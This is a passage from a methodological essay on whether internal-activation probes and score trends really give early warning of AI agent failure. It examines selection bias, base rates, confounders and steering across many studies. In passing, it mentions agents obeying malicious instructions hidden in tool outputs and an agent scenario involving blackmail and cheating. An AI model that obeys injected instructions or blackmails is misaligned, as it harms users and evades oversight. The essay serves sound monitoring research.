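- The system does pass through a bifurcation, but the parameter changes too fast or too irregularly for a gradual trend to show.

A failing AI run could resemble any of these. A misleading web page is an outside shock to an agent, and an unlucky choice of token is a random fluctuation.

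Variance can also rise when no transition is coming. Noise that gradually gets stronger produces an almost perfect upward trend, as Masuda (2026) points out in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*. Masuda's method raises an alarm only when the accelerating curve that the formula predicts fits much better than a straight line. Jäger and Füllsack (2019) identify classes of systems that always show the usual signals but never have a critical transition, in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*. A rise in the variance or autocorrelation of a probe's score therefore needs the same evidence as any other proposed precursor.

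### A population that collapses by chance

Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, asked what a researcher would see after selecting systems because they had collapsed. They simulated a population in which individuals are born and die at random. With n individuals, the birth and death rates are

b(n) = eKn² / (n² + h²)

d(n) = en + a.

The code in Boettiger's notebook *Prosecutor Fallacy As Large Deviations* (2013) sets e = 0.5, K = 1,000, h = 200 and a = 180. Births and deaths then balance at about 504 individuals, which is the stable state, and again at about 250. Below 250, deaths exceed births and the population tends to die out. Because the parameters stay fixed, the population never approaches a bifurcation and can collapse only through chance fluctuations.

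That happened in 266 simulations. The total was almost certainly 20,000, although the preprint gives both 20,000 and 1,000. The notebook runs 20 batches of 1,000, the authors' later work also gives 20,000, and 266 out of 20,000 is 1.3%, which fits the preprint's statement that about 1% of simulations collapsed.

Boettiger and Hastings then took the stretch just before each collapse and calculated the variance and autocorrelation in a sliding window. They summarised the trend in each with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of values:

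τ = (pairs in which the later value is higher − pairs in which it is lower) / all pairs.

If the variance in four successive windows were 1, 3, 2 and 4, five of the six pairs would rise and one would fall, so τ would be (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A steady rise gives 1 and a steady fall gives −1.

For both variance and autocorrelation, τ tended to be more positive before a collapse than in simulations that had not been selected for collapsing. Someone who had collected only the 266 histories could have taken this as evidence that the populations were losing stability, even though nothing about them had changed.

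The bias is a tendency across many series, so a single τ is weak evidence. In an earlier trial, described in Boettiger's *prosecutor's fallacy initial look* (2012), 129 of 1,000 simulated populations collapsed, and τ ranged from −1 to 1 among both the collapsed populations and the survivors. *Practical guide to using Kendall's τ in the context of forecasting critical transitions* shows that the result also depends on details of the analysis, whether or not a system is approaching a transition. In Boettiger's notebook, the window before a collapse contains 200 measurements, while the comparison uses the first 501 measurements of each series. A difference in length can change how widely τ varies, but it doesn't obviously explain why τ tends to be higher in the collapsed series.

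The standard significance test for τ would make matters worse. It assumes independent values, but neighbouring sliding windows share most of their data, so their variances are strongly autocorrelated. Boettiger and Hastings note that under this test any large enough data set will give a significant trend.

They also tried an estimate based on a model, which did not show the bias in the collapsed series. Their work on the limits of detection explains the method. One model has a constant recovery rate, and the other has a stability parameter that changes steadily over time:

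r(t) = r₀ − mt.

The researcher fits both models to the series and computes

δ = 2(log L₁ − log L₀),

where L₁ is the likelihood under the changing model and L₀ the likelihood under the constant one. Simulating new series from each fitted model then shows how often a given δ would be a false alarm or a missed warning. The likelihood judges each measurement given the one before it. That is probably why a lucky or unlucky excursion disturbs it less than it disturbs a variance. The abstract claims only that the approach is "less subject to this bias", and it works only when the two models describe the system reasonably well.

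### Whether a chance excursion is still a warning

Rising variance might still be a useful signal even if it also precedes chance collapses, since a fishery manager may not care about the cause. Boettiger and Hastings answered this objection in the 2012 paper by saying that the large excursion itself produces the pattern, whether or not it leads to a collapse, but they gave no example.

By their account, the ecologist John Drake took up the objection in 2013 and argued that the bias could help to forecast purely random transitions, which scientists had thought impossible. Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, called this interpretation "too generous" and supplied the missing example. They used a process with only one stable state, so there was nothing for it to collapse into:

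dX = −αX dt + σ dB

where B is random noise, α = 5 and σ = 3.5. The standard deviation of X is σ/√(2α), or 1.1. They selected series that at some point fell to −4, which is 3.6 standard deviations below the mean, and analysed the 1,500 measurements before that point. Variance and autocorrelation again tended to rise, as they did before collapses in the population model.

This happens because large excursions are rare but quick. The average wait for an excursion of size L grows roughly like e^(L²/σ²), while the excursion's duration grows only like log(L/σ). With the values above, a standard approximation gives an average wait of roughly 100 time units, but the path from 1 to 3.6 standard deviations takes only about a quarter of a unit. To get that far so quickly, the process has to take many steps in the same direction, which raises the autocorrelation. Reaching an unusual value also raises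 the variance.

Selecting moments when a score is high can make the average score appear to build up beforehand, even if the score is only noise. In AR(1) noise with autocorrelation φ, a score that is L above its mean is expected to have been Lφᵏ above it k steps earlier. If φ = 0.9 and a researcher aligns moments when the score is 3 standard deviations above its mean, the average will be about 0.6 standard deviations above the mean 15 steps earlier and 1.3 at 8 steps earlier. This can happen when someone picks runs because the score spiked, or when a monitor stops a run because the score crossed a threshold and the stop is logged as a failure. If annotators locate the failure from the output alone, the effect arises only to the extent that the score and the failure are linked.

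The example doesn't fully refute Drake's suggestion. A population that has already fallen a long way towards 250 is more likely to collapse soon than one at 504. For a warning, though, what matters is how many excursions continue. In the process with one stable state, the chance of getting from a distance x to a distance L before returning to the mean is

∫₀ˣ e^(αy²/σ²) dy / ∫₀ᴸ e^(αy²/σ²) dy.

With L = 4, an excursion that gets halfway to −4 goes on to reach it about 2% of the time, and one that gets three quarters of the way reaches it about 8% of the time. An alarm at either point would nearly always be false, and a later alarm would leave very little time. The rise in variance also adds little to knowing that X is already far from its mean.

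### Base rates in the invented example

The error in reasoning from the 266 collapses is called the prosecutor's fallacy, which is mistaking the probability of the evidence given guilt for the probability of guilt given the evidence. *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values* discusses a case in which the evidence would appear with probability 0.996 if the suspect were guilty, about 250 times the probability if the suspect were innocent. But if each of 1,001 people was equally likely to be guilty before the evidence was considered, the probability that the suspect is guilty is only 20%.

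The researcher in the invented example makes the same mistake by reasoning from 8 out of 10 failures. Suppose they now check all 1,000 runs and get these invented results:

| | Jump | No jump | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Did not fail | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

The jump occurs in 60% of all 50 failures, compared with 80% of the 10 memorable ones. The memorable failures may have been unusual, but chance could also explain the difference, since a random sample of 10 from the 50 would include at least 8 with the jump about 14% of the time.

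Of the 220 runs with the jump, 30 fail, or 13.6%. The same figure follows from Bayes' theorem:

P(fail given jump) = (0.60 × 0.05) / (0.60 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95) = 0.136.

The jump helps predict failure. Of the 220 runs with it, 30 failed (14%), compared with 5% of all runs and 2.6% of runs without it. If the runs are independent, the true failure rate for runs with the jump could plausibly lie between 10% and 19%. But if the jump were used as an alarm, 190 of the 220 alarms would be false. It also occurs in 20% of the comparison runs, four times what a 5% limit on false alarms allows.

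A jump that is three times as common in failures multiplies the odds of failure by three, whatever those odds were. Its value as a warning therefore depends on how often runs fail:

| Share of all runs that fail | Share of runs with the jump that fail |
|---|---|
| 50% | 75% |
| 5% | 13.6% |
| 1% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% |

Many studies use equal numbers of failures and successes, as HalluSAE did with 900 hallucinated and 900 factual answers. This makes comparing the two groups efficient, but the share of correct alarms in such a data set corresponds to the first row. To find the share in real use, the researcher must put the real failure rate into the formula.

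*Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* reports that variability rose before every known financial crash in its historical data, but it also found seven other strong rises that no crash followed. A researcher who looked only at the crashes would have missed those seven and could have taken rising variability for a perfect predictor.

### Rules for choosing the runs

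The count of 30 failures and 190 successes is only as reliable as the rules for choosing which runs to include and which steps to read. The researcher should write these rules down before looking at the scores.

The analysis should include every failure that meets the definition, or a random sample if there are too many to annotate. If the logging system loses the activations of runs that crash, only failures that ended without a crash will remain, and the researcher should report how many are missing. Failures should not be excluded because their scores "look odd", since the selection would then depend on the signal being tested.

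Comparison runs need an equally explicit rule, such as all runs on the same tasks during the same week, or a random 200 of them. Choosing only smooth successes can be very misleading. Suppose the researcher had compared the 50 failures with 100 smooth runs, only 5 of which contained the jump. With the same 5% failure rate, the researcher would have estimated that 39% of runs with the jump fail, almost three times the true figure.

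Comparing failures only with smooth runs leaves out near-failures, in which the agent makes a mistake and recovers, or passes its tests only after several attempts. Suppose 100 of the 950 successes were near-failures, and the jump occurred in 70 of them and in 120 (14%) of the other 850 successes. Dropping the near-failures would raise the share of jumps followed by failure from 13.6% to 20%. Keeping them as a separate group is more informative. A jump in 60% of failures, 70% of near-failures and 14% of smooth runs would suggest that it is associated with difficulty in general and is little help in predicting whether the agent will recover. Runs that a person stopped or corrected should form another group, since nobody knows how they would have ended.

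Successes also have no onset, so the researcher has to decide where in each one to look for the jump. Searching the whole run would be unfair, because in failures a jump counts only if it falls in the ten steps before onset. If the jump occurs in 20% of ten-step stretches, and the stretches are independent, 89% of successful 100-step runs will contain at least one.

The researcher can avoid this by using the groups of 20 from the permutation test, in which each success takes its reference time from a failure. If the failure begins at step 52, the researcher reads steps 42 to 51 in all 20 runs. If possible, the comparison runs should come from the same task, so that step 52 is a similar point in each. When failures are common, the comparison should also include runs that fail later. A run that will fail at step 80 has not yet failed at step 52, and a monitor would have no way to exclude it.

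Lining up all runs at their last step can create a false difference between failures and successes, because runs end for different reasons. A successful agent usually stops after submitting its answer, whereas a failing one may continue until it runs out of steps. Suppose successes end at step 60 and failures at step 100, and the score rises by 0.02 standard deviations per step in every run. Eight steps before the end, the failures will score 0.8 standard deviations higher, because that point is step 92 for them and step 52 for the successes. The last steps of a failure may also come well after its onset, as they did for the web agent searching for cats in Seattle.

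Lining up runs at the end is still reasonable when the question is about the end, such as whether a finished run should go to a human reviewer. For a claim about early warning, the researcher should check that the difference remains both when counting steps from the start and when using reference times. A difference that appears only when counting back from the end probably reflects how runs finish.

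### Repeating the same prompt

If failures and successes come from different prompts, the signal may only separate hard prompts from easy ones. Sampling the same prompt many times avoids this because every run starts from the same input. A language model usually picks each token at random from a probability distribution, so one prompt can lead to both correct and incorrect answers.

Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, used this design with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model with 28 layers. The study had 61 prompts, most of them chosen to provoke hallucinations in different ways, and sampled 20 completions of each at a temperature of 0.7, which allows moderate randomness. A program searched each completion for expected words and classified it as correct, hallucinated or neither. The comparison kept only prompts with at least 2 correct and 2 hallucinated completions:

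| Type of prompt | Prompts | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a false premise | 14 | 12 |
| Mentions an invented person, place or theory | 22 | 8 |
| Asks for a fact | 14 | 4 |
| Arithmetic | 4 | 2 |
| Repeats a common misconception | 3 | 1 |
| Needs several steps of reasoning | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 61 | 27 |

(Akarlar's summary lists 13 false-premise prompts as kept, but the full results contain 12, the number that fits the total of 27.)

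Akarlar cached up to six correct and six hallucinated runs per prompt and compared the model's next-token probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. At step 0, before the model has written anything, the divergence is exactly zero because every run has the same input. At step 1, it ranged from 0.12 to 19.25. Akarlar counted the runs as separated when the divergence exceeded 0.5, which happened at step 1 for 23 of the 25 prompts in this analysis and at step 2 for the other two, both arithmetic.

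A correct run and a hallucinated run of the same prompt have identical activations at step 0, so a precursor that distinguishes them cannot appear at that step. The outcome depends on the random choices that follow.

The difference at step 1 is harder to interpret because the runs usually contain different text by then. When asked for the capital of Myanmar, the model answered "Naypyidaw" in a correct run and "Yangon" in a hallucinated one. If the onset is the first token of the wrong city, the activations separate only after the failure has begun. Akarlar acknowledges that the method measures the consequences of the split between the runs, not the mechanism behind it.

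Any two small groups of runs would show some separation by chance. Akarlar measured the distance between the groups' average activations, which have 1,536 numbers each, and divided it by a pooled standard deviation. If that is the typical standard deviation of one number, two random groups of six runs would be about 23 apart. Akarlar reports much larger values, above 50 by step 5, but shuffling the labels within each prompt would give a better estimate of the separation expected by chance.

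The study also shows why comparing different prompts can mislead. A probe on the step-0 activations predicted how often each prompt led to hallucinations, with a correlation of 0.78 at layer 15. Within each type of prompt, the correlation was weaker and not significant (−0.05 for invented subjects, −0.20 for false premises and 0.45 for facts). The probe had apparently learned mainly to recognise the type of prompt.

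In another experiment, Akarlar copied activations from one run into another run of the same prompt. Inserting an activation from a hallucinated run turned 87.5% of correct runs into hallucinations at the most effective layer, and 68.5% on average across layers. Inserting an activation from a correct run corrected 33.3% of hallucinated runs at the best layer, and 16.0% on average. Akarlar concludes that hallucination is easy to enter and hard to leave.

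That conclusion needs a better baseline, namely how often these runs would have ended in hallucination anyway. Akarlar instead compares the 87.5% with how often a fresh sample is correct (10.4%). Fresh samples of the 27 prompts ended in hallucination about 55% of the time. Continuing the correct runs without a change, or inserting an activation from another correct run, would provide the better baseline, but the reported controls include neither. Each rate also comes from only 24 trials on 8 prompts, and Akarlar describes the results for the best layers as exploratory.

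Akarlar calls the 27 prompts "bifurcating", but in the theory of critical slowing down, a bifurcation happens when a slow change in conditions destroys a stable state. With these prompts, the conditions are identical and a random choice decides the outcome. The nearest parallel is therefore a collapse by chance, and the theory gives no reason to expect variance or autocorrelation to rise before one.

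Because of how the prompts were selected, the results apply only to prompts on which the model sometimes hallucinated and sometimes answered correctly, and nearly half of those contain a false premise. The 34 excluded prompts include many on which the model hallucinated every time, so there are no correct answers to compare those runs with. The design also tends to miss rare failures. If a prompt leads to a hallucination 5% of the time and to a correct answer otherwise, 20 samples have only a 26% chance of including the required 2 hallucinations. Raising that chance to 90% would take 77 samples. At a failure rate of 1%, 20 samples would include 2 hallucinations for fewer than 2% of prompts.

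For an agent, a researcher could apply the same design partway through a run. They would save the complete state at a step where the score has just jumped, save states from matched runs without a jump, and sample perhaps 50 continuations from each. The share of continuations that fail estimates the risk at that moment without relying on how the original run ended. If the states with a jump lead to no more failures than the others, the jump in the original failures was probably a coincidence. If they lead to more, the jump marks a real difference in risk, although the text already in the context could explain that difference.

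## Ruling out run length, task difficulty and visible text

The jump in the invented example could be a by-product of something simpler, such as the step number or the difficulty of the task, even if it is real, comes before the onset and is more common in failing runs than in fairly chosen comparison runs. A researcher can check for such a confounder by measuring how well it predicts failure by itself, comparing only runs that share its value, or removing it from the activations before training the probe.

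### Position in the run and step limits

Activations depend on all the preceding text, so a probe can often recover a run's length from them. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* recovered run length from an agent's activations with an R² of up to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Length predicts failure when failing runs last longer, as they usually do if failing means running out of steps.

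Another invented agent has a limit of 30 steps. Its failures all stop at step 30, and its successes finish between steps 8 and 20. If a researcher takes a reading three steps before the end of every run, the readings come from step 27 in failures and from steps 5 to 17 in successes. The step number alone then separates failures from successes with an AUROC of 1, much as PREWARN's length-only rule separated loops almost perfectly without giving any warning.

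Reading each run at a fixed fraction of its length has the same problem, because nobody knows the final length until the run ends. The study of task difficulty tested this with Automata, a published monitor that reads an agent's actions. Its AUROC was 0.630 a quarter of the way through each run, but 0.566 at a fixed turn with a similar amount of the run to read. Final length alone gave an AUROC of 0.614.

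The baseline is a classifier that sees only the step number and the number of tokens so far. It should be able to fit both curves and straight lines. Matching runs by step is even simpler. Within each group of 20 from the permutation test, the researcher reads all runs at the same steps, so the step number can't separate failures from successes.

### Why linear removal leaves traces

The third check is to remove the step number from the activations. The usual method fits a straight line to each number in the activation and keeps what is left over:

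h′(t) = h(t) − a − b·t.

In the data used for the fit, h′ has no linear correlation with the step number t. But h′ can still depend nonlinearly on t, and even a linear probe can use that dependence.

Suppose two of the numbers in the activation are t and (t − 15.5)², and the researcher has recorded each step from 1 to 30 equally often. The fit removes the first number completely. The second is high at both ends of the run and low in the middle, so its linear correlation with t is zero and the fit leaves it unchanged. It is about 132 at step 27 and at most about 110 at steps 5 to 17. A probe that reads only this number will still rank every failure of the 30-step agent above every success, even though it depends only on t.

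We should expect such curves when activations wander. For example, the second principal component of a random walk moves in one direction and then returns. Subtracting the average activation at each step removes curved trends too, but the spread of the activations may still depend on the step. The researcher can check for any remaining dependence by training a flexible classifier to predict the step from the cleaned activations.

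Removing the step number also removes part of any real precursor that builds up steadily during failing runs. A drop in AUROC after removal therefore doesn't show how much of the original signal was spurious.

### Task difficulty

Suppose the researcher now divides the invented results for all 1,000 runs into hard tasks and easy ones:

| Tasks | Failures with the jump | Other runs with the jump |
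|---|---|---|
| Hard | 29 of 40 (73%) | 110 of 152 (72%) |
| Easy | 1 of 10 (10%) | 80 of 798 (10%) |
| All | 30 of 50 (60%) | 190 of 950 (20%) |

Within each group of tasks, hard and easy, the jump is as common in successful attempts as in failed ones. It predicts failure overall only because it is more common on hard tasks, where 21% of attempts fail, compared with 1% on easy tasks. It doesn't help predict which attempt at a task will fail.

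An AUROC computed over many tasks can hide this, because it is a weighted average:

AUROC(pooled) = w · AUROC(within tasks) + (1 − w) · AUROC(between tasks),

where w is the share of pairs in which the failing and the successful run are attempts at the same task. The study of task difficulty gives an example with two programming tasks, each attempted ten times by the same agent. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that knows only the two failure rates has a pooled AUROC of 0.90, yet it gives every attempt at a task the same score, so its AUROC within tasks is 0.5. With 500 tasks, w was only about 0.07%, which makes the pooled figure almost entirely a comparison between tasks.

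The study's activation probes did little better than chance within tasks. For its 40-layer agent model, the average AUROC was 0.513, and no combination of layer and turn gave a significant result. A baseline using three measures of length had a pooled AUROC 0.03 to 0.09 higher than the best probe's after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns, but it was also at chance within tasks (0.502 to 0.503). After a fixed number of turns, length probably reflects mostly how much text the task and its files contain.

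These results don't rule out a weak signal, since the study could reliably detect only a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or more. Prediction was also better later in the run and for weaker models. On another set of runs, a predictor based on the agent's behaviour improved from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. In a comparison of 17 models, the score was 0.832 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest.

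Many studies avoid splitting a task's runs between the training and test data, but this does not rule out task difficulty as an explanation. A probe can still learn general signs of difficulty, such as a long bug report, that also appear in new tasks. The researcher needs to compare failures with successes on the same task, or at least add a baseline that predicts failure from the task description.

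### A change in the input

When an agent opens a file, loads a page or receives an error message, its input changes and so do its activations, sometimes without affecting what the agent does. According to *Latent Undertow*, a single typo rotated the direction that a probe reads by 43° to 56° at the affected token, although the model's response stayed substantively the same. Most of the effect was gone within about ten tokens.

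If the jump in the invented example usually follows an error message, the message may explain both the jump and the failure. Researchers can then use the arrival of such a message as the baseline and choose matching comparison runs that also received one. They can also replay the recorded text with the message replaced by neutral text of the same length. If the jump disappears, the score was responding to the message. The score might still be a useful warning, but searching for error messages could work just as well.

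### Text that already reveals the failure

A transcript can show that a run is going badly before the score changes, as when the invented agent wrote, two steps before the jump, that its approach was not working. Real failures can be just as visible in the transcript. *ARLArena* (2026) compares runs in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Successful agents more often went on to examine, open and take things, while failing agents tended to keep moving around. The number of recent interactions with objects would be an easy baseline to compute.

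A stronger baseline predicts the outcome from all the text up to the step where the probe is applied. It could be a classifier based on word counts or another language model. If the baseline is weak or lacks part of the text, the activations will seem to add more information about the outcome than they do.

*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that activation probes could predict an agent's failure from the first round in a crafting game and an online shop. The paper's "surface" scorer was barely better than chance at that point, but it used only the agent's confidence in its own tokens, text lengths and the number of earlier error messages. It didn't read the task, which the activations depend on. Each task had four or eight attempts, so comparing attempts at the same task would show how much of the probes' advantage came from recognising hard tasks.

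### The Goal-Drift Probes study

*Goal-Drift Probes*, whose abstract is on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, makes one of the strongest claims of this kind. It trained linear probes on a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct agent in ALFWorld and predicted failure "three steps in advance" with an AUROC of 0.989. The abstract lists an unusually large number of controls:

| Control | AUROC | Explanation it excludes | Explanation that remains |
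|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels and random projections | Far below 0.989 | Chance, or a result that any projection would give | Any real difference between the runs, including a confounder |
| Behavioural baseline | Far below 0.989 | The behaviour that the baseline measures | Other clues in the text |
| Linear removal of the step number | At least 0.939 at every layer | A straight-line readout of the step | Curved traces of the step, or lack of progress |
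| New types of task | 0.99 on average | Recognition of particular task types | Differences in difficulty within a type |
| Two collections with new random seeds | 0.88 to 0.91 | Quirks of the first collection | Confounders present in every collection |
| A different model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.97 to 0.98 | A quirk of one model | Confounders that come from the environment |

It is unclear what the three steps are measured from. The abstract's question, whether drift is detectable "before the failing action is emitted", suggests counting back from that action. But the abstract doesn't define the failing action or specify which step of a successful run serves as the comparison.

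This matters because many ALFWorld failures may contain no such action. *RLAnything* (2026) trains agents in the same environment, and its instructions to a language model describe a failed run as one that did not finish within the maximum number of steps. If *Goal-Drift Probes* counts failures the same way, it may be counting the three steps back from the step limit. An agent that still hasn't found the right object three steps before the limit will almost certainly fail, and anyone reading the transcript could see that.

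Removing the step number would only partly deal with this. Apart from the curved traces, the activations could still encode that the agent has searched many places without success, which reflects the text as well as the time. The probes also decoded the agent's task with 83.4% balanced accuracy, so they probably had information about difficulty. Testing on new task types doesn't remove that information, because some tasks within each type may be harder than others.

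The study reports that the probe directions for different kinds of failure were similar, with cosines of at least 0.79, and presents this as evidence of a single "about-to-fail" axis. A shared confounder would produce the same result. For example, if every kind of failure ends in a long run without progress, a probe that detects lack of progress would work for all of them. Researchers could test for goal drift more directly by measuring how well the task can be decoded at each step and checking whether decoding gets worse before failures.

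The controls are good evidence that activations late in a run distinguish failures from successes, and that this holds across more than one model and set of runs. They are much weaker evidence of a change that comes before the failure. Ruan and colleagues used ALFWorld as a stress test for early stopping because the signal there was weak. Both results could be right if evidence of failure builds up during the run. Comparing attempts at the same task and the same step, with a strong text reader as the baseline, would show whether the activations add to that evidence.

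### A robot policy with part of its view blocked

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) studied OpenVLA, an open model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. They ran it on five simulated tasks with 20 trials each. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle reduced the number of successful trials from 57 to 17 out of 100.

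They then trained a probe to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. In failed episodes with the rectangle, the probe ranked the last 15 steps before the failure above other steps with an AUROC of 0.972. A baseline that measured how much the robot's chosen action varied under small changes to the image performed at chance (0.496).

Mahato and Ren warn that the probe may instead be detecting the visual shift, a familiar starting state or similar neighbouring frames. The rectangle's presence alone can't explain the 0.972, because the rectangle was there at every step in the comparison. The same probe reached only 0.689 on episodes with the image shifted sideways or vertically, which it had not seen in training. It therefore seems to respond to more than the rectangle, but much of its performance did not carry over. Mahato and Ren say it could still be detecting general image quality or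 progress through the task.

Progress through the episode seems an especially likely explanation for the probe's results. In the failed episodes used for training, the positive examples came from the last 20 steps before the failure and the negative ones from more than 60 steps before it. Every positive step therefore came later than every negative step from the same episode, so a probe could learn to separate them from elapsed time alone. A baseline that uses only the step number would test this.

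The signal may also come from the starting states. Training and test runs used the same tasks, starting states and random seed, so the probe may have learned when particular starting states lead to failure. The time of failure is also uncertain, because when the automatic rules found no specific mistake, the study used the time-out instead, which could be long after the robot had lost any chance of recovering. Mahato and Ren therefore claim only that the activations separate these steps in retrospect, and they call for a comparison with what can be learned from the images alone.

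### Signals that are already there at the prompt

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, examined a web agent that sometimes tries to use buttons or fields that don't exist. At each step, the agent had a list of possible actions, and any action not on it counted as a hallucination. Of 2,071 actions, 32.6% were hallucinations. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt, before the agent had written any of the action, predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.80.

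As with Ashok and May's probes, the order is clear, but the result doesn't show a change during the run. The prompt already contains the task, the page and the agent's earlier actions. The most common hallucinations were attempts to use elements, such as a search box, that weren't on the page. A reader might predict many of these hallucinations by checking whether the page had a search box.

A score that is high from the start can still help decide which runs to watch. To look for a change as well, a researcher can separate the starting score from the later movement:

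log(p/(1 − p)) = a + b · s(0) + c · [s(t) − s(0)],

where p is the probability of failure and s(0) is the score at the prompt. If c is zero, the later movement adds nothing to what the score at the prompt already predicted. If it is positive, a rise during the run predicts failure even among runs that started with the same score. Repeating one prompt many times, as Akarlar did, makes s(0) identical in every run and leaves only the movement.

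*REACT* (2026) tested probes for risk in a model's written reasoning, both just before the reasoning began and during it. Just before it began, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.833 in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.859 in one with 8 billion. On three families of test data, reading the larger model's activations during the reasoning raised AUROC by only 0.001, 0.013 and 0.066 over reading them at the prompt. In the first two families, the probes predicted risk almost as well before the reasoning began as during it.

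A score can also reflect the situation without predicting what the model will do. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, by Fomin, David and LeVi, tests three ways of monitoring for harmful text or actions before they occur, each on a different family of models, and reports negative results for all three. One used directions for emotion concepts in a scenario where an agent could commit blackmail. Anthropic's method with the "desperate" direction is similar, so a high score on that direction may reflect a desperate situation rather than an impending decision to cheat.

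### What activations can add to the text

There is a general reason to compare probes with text readers. Let O be everything the model has received and written so far, and let A be its activation. The model computes A from O by a fixed function, A = f(O). Any prediction rule h that uses the activation is therefore also a rule that uses the text, because

h(A) = h(f(O)).

A reader with unlimited computing power could run the model on the text O and calculate the activation A, so the best possible reader of O must predict the outcome Y at least as well as the best possible reader of A. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, states this as I(Y; A | O) = 0, meaning that the activation adds no information about Y once the text is known.

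The argument holds only if O is complete. If an outside reader can't see the system prompt or the model's private reasoning, the activation may well contain something new to that reader. Real readers also have limited computing power and training data. A simple probe can sometimes read information directly from an activation, while a text classifier might need far more examples to find it. Experiments are therefore needed to measure whether activations help in practice.

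Gao did so in four settings, giving the text readers the same information the model had at the time of the prediction. The reader for high-stakes requests used word patterns. In the other three settings, the readers also used forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model.

| Prediction | Text reader | Activations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 0.940 | 0.945 | 0.957 |
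| Whether the model will refuse | 0.907 | 0.942 | 0.943 |
| Whether an agent will obey a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output | 0.786 | 0.803 | 0.799 |
| Whether a web agent will fail | 0.850 | 0.874 | 0.871 |

(The figures are AUROCs. Those for refusals cover only the 762 requests that were not in the training data.)

Adding activations to the text reader helped most with high-stakes requests and refusals. With thresholds set to allow 5% false alarms, it raised the share caught from 38% to 64% for high-stakes requests and from 62% to 71% for refusals. Part of the gain on high-stakes requests may come from using a simple word-based reader as the comparison. For the hidden instructions, the text reader alone caught 2 of 38 cases and the combination caught 1. The improvement for the web agent was small enough that it could be due to chance.

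Another reason to use activations is that they take less computation to monitor. In Gao's tests, recording them caused no measurable delay for a single request, whereas a second language model has to read the whole text. A probe that only matches a strong text reader could still be the better monitor if it takes less computation, but it wouldn't be evidence that the model contained a sign of failure missing from the transcript.

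### Prediction and cause

A monitor can predict failure without measuring its cause. For example, an error message might raise the monitor's score and also make the agent more likely to fail. The score would then predict failure, but lowering it would not remove the message. To find out whether the internal change contributes to the failure, researchers have to alter that change and see whether the failure rate changes.

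The usual intervention is steering, as in Anthropic's experiment with the "desperate" direction. Aghzal and colleagues steered their web agent and corrected up to 85% of hallucinated actions, but also turned 7% of valid actions into hallucinations. This is strong evidence that the direction can influence what the agent does. But they steered after the agent had begun to write the action, as it started to name a page element, so the result doesn't show that the signal they found at the end of the prompt causes the hallucinations.

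The direction also depended on the format of the prompt. Changing the list of actions from JSON, a data format, to a numbered list made both prediction and steering much less effective. Part of what the probe had learned was apparently the layout of the list.

Whether steering helps overall depends on how common failures are. If the two rates held for every action, steering all of them would reduce hallucinations from 32.6% to about 10%. If only 5% of actions had been hallucinations to begin with, it would raise the figure to about 7%. Steering everything is worthwhile only when more than about 7.6% of actions are hallucinations, since

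0.85p > 0.07(1 − p) only if p > 0.076.

One way to reduce the harm is to steer only when a probe's score is high. *REACT* does this, and reports that it has mainly been shown to avoid unnecessary changes to harmless responses.

A convincing test of cause needs several controls. Mahato and Ren suggest finding the feature on one set of tasks, changing it on others, and checking that actions and outcomes move in the predicted direction. Any large enough disturbance can change what a model does, so the test should check that random directions of the same size don't have the same effect. Steering can also push activations to values they never reach naturally, so a closer test of a claimed precursor would be to hold its score at its usual level in runs where it would otherwise jump. If failures become less common, the jump probably contributed to them; otherwise, it may still be a good predictor.

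Good prediction doesn't guarantee that acting on an alarm will help, either. The study of task difficulty cites work in which a critic predicted failures well on recorded runs, but intervening on its warnings reduced success by disrupting runs that would otherwise have succeeded. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) points out that choosing among completed attempts has been more reliable, since it leaves each run undisturbed. When the study of task difficulty replayed recorded programming runs under fixed token budgets, stopping unpromising runs solved more tasks only if the monitor's within-task AUROC was at least 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget. The early monitors it tested reached 0.50 to 0.55.

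## Confirming the signal on runs that played no part in finding it

So far, the researcher in the invented example has tested the jump on the same 1,000 runs where they found it. Corrections for the search cover only the choices the researcher remembers making, and few people remember every plot they looked at. A test on new runs needs no such correction, as long as the researcher makes every choice before seeing them.

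### Freezing the signal before the test

The researcher divides the runs into three parts, for discovery, for setting the threshold and for the final test.

1. Make the division before looking at any scores, and keep all attempts at a task in the same part.
2. Search the discovery part freely, trying any layer, window or probe.
3. Write down the complete rule, including the definition of the onset.
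4. Set the threshold on successful runs from the second part.
5. Apply the rule to the test part once, and report the result whatever it is.

For the invented agent, the rule might use direction 7 at layer 21. At each step, a program subtracts the average of the previous ten scores from the average of the latest three. It keeps the largest difference so far and raises an alarm when that exceeds the threshold. The failure's onset is the first wrong action. If the researcher leaves any of this open, even whether to keep the largest difference or the average one, they can later pick the version that works best on the test runs. They should also choose in advance the baselines, the false-alarm budget and the smallest number of failures that would make the test worth reporting.

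A test part works only once. If the result is disappointing and the researcher tries another window, the test runs have become discovery data.

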